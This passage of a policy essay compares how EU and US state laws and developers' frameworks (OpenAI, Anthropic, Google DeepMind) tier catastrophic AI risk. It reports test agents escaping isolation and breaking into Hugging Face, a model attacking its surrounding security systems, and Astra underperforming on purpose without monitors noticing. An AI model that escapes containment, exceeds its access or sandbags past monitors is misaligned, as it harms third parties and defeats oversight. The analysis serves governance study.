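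The drawback is that the laws treat all catastrophes above the threshold alike. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological attack with more than 50 victims, which includes a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction. The developer then adds a filter that stops nine out of ten amateurs but none of the experts who could design a pathogen capable of killing everyone. The chance of a catastrophe falls to about 1 in 9,200, but the expected deaths from extinction are still 80,000 because the chance of extinction hasn't changed.

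A developer could avoid this mistake by setting separate thresholds for help to amateurs and help to experts. The Code encourages signatories to do this by requiring a tier above the model's current abilities, while the three states leave the choice to the developer. Loss of control raises a similar issue. A model that escapes its developer and causes $2 billion of damage would be a catastrophic risk, and so would a model that permanently takes over, but only the second would be existential.

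### Is computing power a good trigger?

All four regimes use training computation as a proxy for risk when deciding which models need attention, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The states' figure mirrors one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The order is no longer in force, but the states kept the number.

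Computing thresholds are open to an obvious criticism, because the link between computing power and danger keeps changing. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, and better methods halve that every year. In two years, a developer could produce the same ability with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well under the American threshold. A developer can also give a small model many of a large model's abilities by training it on the large model's answers. Some models improve when they use more computing on each answer, which the thresholds exclude because it happens after training.

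California's legislators acknowledged in their findings, in the text that AGORA reproduces, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. Fixed thresholds can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models will cross 10<sup>25</sup> operations, including some that are far behind the best.

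The reply is that a developer can work out the computing power before it starts training, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. A common approximation for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the pieces of text in the training data, each about the length of a short word. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the size of the training data would decide which side of the EU threshold it falls on:

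| Training data | Calculation | Operations | Over 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |

The developer therefore knows its legal position months before release and can hire testers and secure its computers in time. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but the developer would learn whether the duties applied only after building the model. It would also have a reason not to test very hard, since it would avoid the duties if the model did poorly on a biology test.

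California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on computing power does well on the first two criteria. Outsiders can estimate computing power from the size of a data centre and the length of a training run, but only roughly if the developer won't share its records.

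Computing power works best as a first filter for deciding who has to look for dangerous abilities. The developer of a harmless model caught by mistake has to do some extra testing and paperwork, but a dangerous model that the filter misses isn't examined at all under these rules. The EU can correct the second mistake, because the Commission can bring a smaller model under the rules by designating it under Annex XIII. In California, the Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature, so a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would stay outside the law until legislators changed the threshold.

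## How do developers tier the risks of their most capable models?

Lawmakers in the EU and three American states expect the largest developers to plan for catastrophic risk, but they mostly let developers choose their own tiers. Developers usually base these tiers on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards once a model reaches them. For example, a developer might decide that any model able to guide a beginner through making a known pathogen needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. The developer can set this rule without estimating how many beginners will try to make one.

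### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas:

| Area | High: the model can | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
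| Cybersecurity | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automate AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

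OpenAI chose these thresholds to mark a meaningful increase in the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is far lower, so an attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under its law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says its wider safety work also covers smaller harms.

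Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, it must halt further development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

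OpenAI tracks an ability this closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, the harm must be severe, and existing tools must not already let people cause it in the same way. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and testers must be able to measure the ability.

Under that last criterion, a danger that nobody knows how to test can stay outside the strictest part of the framework, however bad it would be. The framework has no High or Critical level specifically for a model that escapes human control. The closest entry is "autonomous replication and adaptation", which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown. OpenAI treats this as a research category because it thinks its account of the threat is not yet mature enough.

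OpenAI also has a different list of risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets tiers for the same four risks as the EU's Code of Practice, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit its new legal duties, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. But the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover persuasion, which the company handles through other policies, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

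### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. The company published version 3.0, a complete rewrite, in February 2026 and version 3.3 by late May. The policy's thresholds include two for chemical and biological weapons and one for AI that speeds up AI research.

The research threshold shows how hard it is to define an ability in words. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Some readers might have thought this meant doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve. A team could double its productivity well before it reached the threshold, because even if it writes code twice as fast, it may still have to wait for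 computing power. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold acceleration that lasts several months.

The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required stronger security for the weights of any model that reached certain thresholds, along with filters and monitoring to prevent misuse. Version 3 introduced Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the company's deployed models, and roadmaps with detailed safety goals. Version 3 also leaves more to the company's discretion than a simple rule would. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it.

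Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a similar policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover weapons, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research. Version 3.0, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates to 22 September 2025, added harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

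### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical model on 7 August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra had reached that level.

As evidence, OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer. It also found a way to gain full control of a well-defended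 operating system from an ordinary user account.

These results fit the definition of Critical fairly well, but OpenAI itself still had to decide whether a browser and an operating system amounted to "many" critical systems, and it chose the stricter level.

OpenAI released Astra two days later with restrictions. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people defending computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI could therefore release a model rated Critical, but only after satisfying itself that its safeguards were good enough.

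OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after an incident during testing in July. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This fell short of the complete halt described in its rule, though the rule applies only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI had not yet formally placed Astra at the Critical level.

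It is harder to tell what "suitable" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical models. In September 2026 the company said the safeguards had to stop malicious users from developing attacks on critical systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It gave no figure for how often either safeguard could fail. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

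Some of OpenAI's results were encouraging. In one test, researchers gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of the tests in one setting, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. When researchers told it to perform badly on purpose in a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

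### Did outsiders confirm the decision?

Outside testing has confirmed that Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for Sol. That score does not by itself show whether a model belongs in the High or Critical tier.

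The strongest outside evidence came after the release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, this one had no planted route for the attacker. The models had to obtain an administrator's stored password data without any hints.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
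| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models formed hypotheses and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in earlier tests. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, presents this behaviour as support for OpenAI's judgement that both models are Critical.

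Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error in AISI's test gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI intended. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and the researchers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The test is therefore good evidence of what Astra can do, but it did not assess whether the public version's safeguards were strong enough to justify releasing it.

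### Claude Opus 5.5 and the problem of proving a negative

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, had reached the company's first chemical and biological threshold but not the second, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic had revised that second threshold's definition in May 2026 to match the threat more closely.

Testers need convincing examples of a model doing the dangerous task a threshold describes to show that it has reached that threshold. Before concluding that it hasn't, they need to be confident that they tried hard enough to get the model to do the task and that nobody else would get better results. An outside laboratory can repeat a test in which the model succeeded, but it can't easily confirm that a model is unable to do the task.

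In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so that less would depend on that one decision.

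Anthropic made the judgement about Opus 5.5 itself. Outsiders may be able to check such decisions, because version 3.2 of the policy lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of its Risk Reports. The trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also approve the choice of reviewers.

### From "the model can" to "this much harm is likely"

A model that can hack is more dangerous if anyone can use it than if only a hundred vetted security teams can, but it would reach the same capability threshold either way.

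AISI describes several of the missing steps. A real attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access to a network, and avoid or outpace the people defending it. The damage would also depend on whose network it is. The developer's tests provide little evidence about most of these factors.

Even a measured safeguard can be difficult to interpret. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that succeeded therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent and each had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be

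1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup> ≈ 59 per cent

The real chance could be lower, because OpenAI has other filters and may notice the repeated attempts, or higher, if the attacker learns from each refusal. A refusal rate is useful for comparing two models, but it doesn't measure the probability of an attack.

### The Oxford memo

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) argues that developers should try to estimate the harm itself. It defines risk tiers by expected harm, so developers have to estimate likelihood and severity, which capability thresholds let them avoid. The memo came out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

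The memo illustrates this with a matrix whose tiers depend on both. Its worked examples are:

| Kind of harm | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively insignificant | 85% chance | 95% chance |
| Serious | 1% chance | 5% chance |

Caputo and colleagues offer these numbers only as an illustration, but taking them literally shows why they also want a quantity attached to each category. If the cut-off is a fixed amount of expected harm, a serious harm must be between 17 times (85 ÷ 5) and 95 times (95 ÷ 1) as bad as an insignificant one. That ratio might be reasonable if the insignificant harm is a lost file and the serious one is a week-long shutdown of a small office, but it is far too small if the serious one is a pandemic. A matrix for catastrophic risks would therefore need much smaller probabilities in the bottom row.

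The memo recommends three methods, in order of preference:

1. **Quantitative tiers**, which use estimates such as an X per cent chance of Y deaths.
2. **Scenario-based tiers**, for risks that nobody can sensibly quantify. The top tier is a harmful scenario that has fully come true, and lower tiers are partial versions of it.
3. **Capability-based tiers**, where even scenarios are unworkable.

According to the memo, cybersecurity risk is a good candidate for quantifying. Organisations already report many attacks, and models will probably break into weak systems before they can break into strong ones, so minor harms should provide some warning and some data. Loss of control is much harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary so widely. The lowest tier might be a model hiding an action from a monitor during a test. A higher tier could be the model copying itself to an outside computer,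 and the highest could be the model preventing anyone from shutting it down.

Most developers start with capabilities, the reverse of what the memo recommends. They do so partly because capability tests are relatively simple and avoid some of the uncertainty in estimates of harm. The memo gives several reasons not to rely on these tests alone. A model's abilities can be uneven, so one that does badly on a test may still be dangerous at a closely related task. Tests also establish only a minimum for what a model can do, and they don't show how much harm would follow if a safeguard failed.

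Caputo and colleagues propose that developers assign a model to a risk tier several times, starting with a forecast before training and continuing after release. Repeating this matters because a model can become riskier without changing, for instance when someone publishes a new jailbreak. They also propose a safety buffer, so that a model close to a threshold goes into the higher tier. The buffer should be wider when measurements are less certain and when the harm is more severe. They think governments should help with information about malicious groups, which an AI company would struggle to collect, and that the public and governments should decide how much risk to accept.

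### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

A risk threshold sets how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule limiting how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds concern the harm people want to prevent. However, risk estimates are unreliable, which makes these thresholds difficult to apply.

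One proposal is to use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would create more risk than that. It would base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, which it can test models against.

Here is how that might work for biological attacks. Say a regulator will accept at most an extra 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over a thousand people. A rough estimate of the chance that a model adds is

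attempts per year × chance of getting past the safeguards × rise in each attempt's chance of success

The last term is the part that depends most on the model's ability. If there are 20 attempts a year and each has a 10 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, the model may raise an attempt's chance of success by at most

0.001 ÷ (20 × 0.1) = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

The developer would then look for an ability that it believes corresponds to that rise, such as reliably correcting a beginner's mistakes in the laboratory, and make that the capability threshold. The figures are invented, and the trouble is that nobody knows the real ones. The limit changes a great deal under other guesses:

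| Guess | Attempts per year | Chance of getting past safeguards | Largest acceptable rise in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2 | 1% | 1 in 20 |
| Middle | 20 | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Pessimistic | 200 | 100% | 1 in 200,000 |

The strictest limit is 10,000 times lower than the loosest. A model that raised the chance of success from 1 per cent to 2 per cent would be acceptable under the optimistic guess, but its effect would be 20 times the limit under the middle guess and 2,000 times the limit under the pessimistic one. Experiments could not settle the matter either, because a study with a few hundred volunteers could not detect a rise of 1 in 2,000, let alone 1 in 200,000.

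This is a serious objection to letting such estimates decide whether a company can release a model, since the company could choose the optimistic row. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit is little help because AI models have no equivalent of flight hours.

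Capability thresholds still depend on uncertain estimates. When OpenAI requires more safeguards for a model that helps beginners create known threats, it relies on assumptions about how many beginners might try and how much harm an attack could do. Calculating the risk explicitly at least makes those assumptions visible, so a biologist or an intelligence agency can challenge them.

The estimates are also more useful for comparing safeguards than for setting an absolute limit. If a new filter halves the chance of getting past the safeguards, it halves the added risk in all three rows, whatever the number of attackers. A developer could therefore choose between a filter and tighter access without knowing which row is most accurate.

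Koessler and colleagues' compromise therefore seems sensible for misuse, provided that someone other than the developer sets the acceptable risk and sees the whole range of estimates. It works less well for loss of control, because there may be no malicious user's attempts to count, and the chance of getting past the safeguards may depend on how well the model can deceive its testers. Developers will probably have to rely on scenarios and capability tests for loss of control for some time, even though the Oxford memo ranks them second and third in order of preference.

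## Does separation leave catastrophic scenarios unaddressed?

Critics worry that separate rules for ordinary and catastrophic risk leave nobody responsible for a catastrophe that thousands of ordinary products cause together. A developer can test whether its model would help someone make a pathogen, but not whether it would contribute to a catastrophe of this kind. Other harms may fit neither set of rules, or occur before the rules apply. Officials who wait for evidence of an irreversible harm may get it only after the harm has happened.

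### Catastrophe from many small harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or causes a decline from which humanity can't recover. The standard example is a superintelligent system that seizes the world's resources to pursue its own goal. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken economies and institutions over years, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

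| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local trouble |
| Spread | Rapidly through almost all of society | Through particular sectors, which then affect one another |
| Course | Fast, with nothing to slow it down | Gradual, as society loses its ability to recover |

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040, in which convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this threatens humanity's existence by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust makes order harder to restore, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate,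 and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario is convincing about how such problems could make each other worse, but less convincing that the damage would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, a local health crisis that quickly became a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that people can't recover from them. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a permanent collapse of civilisation is possible but extremely unlikely.

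Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version, in which small harms accumulate into a catastrophe that is not necessarily existential. This version is easier to accept, and it is enough to support the objection because governments would want to prevent such a catastrophe too.

### Does any rule catch eroded trust?

Suppose publishers use language models to write cheap local news, some of it false. Political groups add fake videos. After several years, many people believe almost nothing they read, and when a long blackout comes, some die because they ignore genuine emergency instructions. Several rules apply along the way:

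| Stage | Rule most likely to apply | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher's AI-written story contains a false claim | The EU's disclosure duty for AI text on matters of public interest | Text for which an editor takes responsibility, and false stories that carry the right label |
| A group uses AI to sway voters | The EU's high-risk rules for systems meant to influence elections, from December 2027 | Falsehoods with no electoral purpose |
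| Millions of people stop trusting the news | The EU's rules on systemic risk | Falsehoods from smaller models |
| People ignore instructions during the blackout | The American state laws, if an AI-driven attack caused the blackout | The years of mistrust that made it deadlier |

The rules are weakest at the third stage. The EU's Code of Practice covers strategic manipulation, which does not include careless publishing. A developer could in principle identify a general loss of trust as a further systemic risk, but the Act's definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, and much smaller models can also write false news stories.

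Nobody is required to add up the results across organizations. If 1,000 publishers each let through 100 false stories a month, each might reasonably regard its own errors as an acceptable residual risk, even though readers would get 100,000 false stories a month in total.

A defender of separate rules could reply that if catastrophe builds up from ordinary harms, enforcing the ordinary rules helps prevent it. For example, a regulator that stops deepfake fraud also protects people's trust in genuine videos, even if nobody mentions existential risk. This reply works less well when each harm is small enough to tolerate and only the total is dangerous.

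Kasirzadeh's own proposal keeps two kinds of oversight. For decisive risks, she recommends centralised controls like those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. She argues that separate frameworks leave blind spots between them, which she calls the "risk fragmentation problem". Connecting the frameworks could address this problem while keeping them separate.

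Such a network would need critical thresholds for raising the alarm. Kasirzadeh leaves the choice of thresholds to later work and suggests computer simulations to refine the idea. Until researchers have these thresholds, the network could record a steady decline in trust for years without showing whether a collapse was close. The data would still help researchers find out which harms were growing.

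### Too diffuse for one law, too large for another

Suppose the furniture retailer from the earlier examples and thousands of other companies let AI agents order their stock. A large factory closes for a week, and all the agents order extra in case of shortages. The extra orders take up shipping space that hospitals need for medicines, and 200 patients die in different cities over several months.

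Ordering stock isn't on the EU's high-risk list, and each agent did what its owner wanted. The deaths exceed California's threshold of 50, but they did not come from a single incident. Even without the single-incident requirement, California's law wouldn't cover them, because no agent helped with a weapon, did anything that would be a serious crime, or escaped control.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes risks by seven characteristics instead of placing them on one scale. Four of them help explain why the shipping crisis is so hard to classify:

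| Characteristic | Attack with a biological weapon | Shipping crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone intend the harm? | Yes | No |
| How many AI agents cause it? | One | Thousands |
| Is the path from cause to harm direct? | Yes | No, the agents' reactions amplify the shortage |
| Is the harm a first-order effect? | Yes | No, the deaths follow from a shortage of shipping |

Chin says developers' capability tests typically cover three catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. He adds environmental risk, geopolitical risk and gradual loss of control, which could happen if people delegated so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take back control. Testing one model before release would be unlikely to detect any of the three risks he adds.

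There is a good case for keeping the American laws narrow. A developer can prepare for someone using its model to make a weapon, but it can hardly prevent a shipping crisis involving other companies' agents. Transport and health regulators could do more to prevent one, perhaps by reserving cargo space for medicines. A law that held developers responsible for every large harm involving AI would also be very hard to enforce.

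The EU's rules are broader. They don't require a single incident, and Chin notes that the Code considers whether a risk could compound or cascade. But a developer applying the Code to the shipping crisis would still see only its own agents. To catch harms like this, a government could have one body look each year for serious AI risks that no regulator is responsible for. In Britain, the central team that Lord Vallance described to peers has a job fairly close to this, monitoring AI risks in general.

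### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. The complaint adds that, according to OpenAI, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models involved had not been released to the public.

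Rules that take effect when a company releases a model are little help in a case like this. The position in July was roughly:

| Rule | Did it apply? |
|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses | No, they had not begun, and testing of this kind is not a listed use |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Doubtful, because the Act largely excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and the Commission could not yet impose fines |
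| California's duty to publish a report on each new model | Only on release |
| California's duty to have a safety framework and follow it | Yes |
| California's duty to report critical safety incidents | Unclear |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | No, they had not taken effect |

California's SB 53 had been in force since 1 January, as Goodwin notes. It requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. OpenAI therefore had legal duties that covered models it had not released. Because those duties came from a law on catastrophic risk, handling catastrophic risk separately gave the state more power over testing in this case than use-based tiers would have.

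The reporting duty is weaker. The Hugging Face incident caused no reported deaths or injuries, and the known damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. To be reportable, it would probably have to qualify as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute at length whether it did. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly in July, but it might not have been obliged to.

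California sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The first alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second alleges that unsafe testing endangers the wider community. Neither claim relies on a law specific to AI, but the Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of another statute could matter.

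The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. California wants penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from misconduct. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count them differently.

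No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). KPBS also reports that Anthropic and Meta have found their systems hacking into places they shouldn't have. Four campaign groups made a broader claim a few days before the state did, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants.

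Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to use more isolated test environments and intervene faster when agents misbehave. These measures are sensible, but California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its existing internal policies. If that is true, new voluntary policies may not be enough.

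In September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws also asked developers to negotiate a framework for the pace of AI development, with independent checks, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, but said the framework would not replace government action.

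A simpler legal change would require developers to report every loss of control that affects a computer outside the company, however little damage it does. The next incident may be worse, and airlines report near misses for a similar reason. Legislators could add this duty without merging the rules for ordinary and catastrophic risk.

### Waiting for evidence

NIST left "speculative risks" out of its 2024 profile but said it might add risks later. Adding them later works well enough for harms that companies can correct, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to revise the profile.

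Defenders of this approach can reply that regular reviews let officials add a danger when its early signs appear. By November 2026, for example, there were enough incidents that a revised profile could list loss of control under NIST's own standard, even though human extinction from AI remained speculative.

Reviews help only if they can change which risks the law covers. According to Goodwin, California's yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". The state could therefore extend the law to more companies every year and still leave out harms like the shipping crisis. The EU's annual review of high-risk uses is similarly limited to the eight existing areas.

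The other reply is precaution, which means acting on a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive. Kasirzadeh describes a tradition of American environmental regulation that can include this principle. Under this principle, incomplete scientific certainty is no reason to reject protection against a potentially catastrophic harm. Taken too far, precaution would require safeguards against every imaginable disaster, which would cost money and could delay useful products.

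Officials could avoid some of this by requiring less evidence for light measures than for burdensome ones. A plausible account of how a harm might happen could be enough to list and monitor it. Evidence from tests could justify stronger security, and officials might need still more evidence before banning a model. NIST's profile is voluntary, so listing loss of control in 2024 would have imposed very little burden.

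### What 272 experts expect

When there are no past cases, officials can at least ask experts in a structured way. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 AI specialists in 37 countries to assess 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

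The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. An expert who put 10 points on level 1, 25 on level 2, 35 on level 3, 20 on level 4 and 10 on level 5 would be giving a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe (level 5) and an average severity of 2.95.

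The researchers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression and weakened institutions |
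| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

The other seven kinds were damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, human rights violations, and loss of privacy.

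Each expert considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
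|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With mitigations, five were still above 10 per cent: the three in the table, plus environmental harm at 12 per cent and inequality and unemployment at 11 per cent. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe from AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones fell by eight percentage points to 9 per cent.

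The result for false information is the most relevant to the objection about small harms. The study put deliberate disinformation in a separate category, so this one mainly covers falsehoods that AI systems spread by accident. Most risk schemes would treat those as an ordinary fault, yet the experts gave them about a one in eight chance of causing a catastrophe. This fits Kasirzadeh's argument but doesn't test it directly. Some experts may have imagined trust gradually collapsing, and others a single very expensive mistake.

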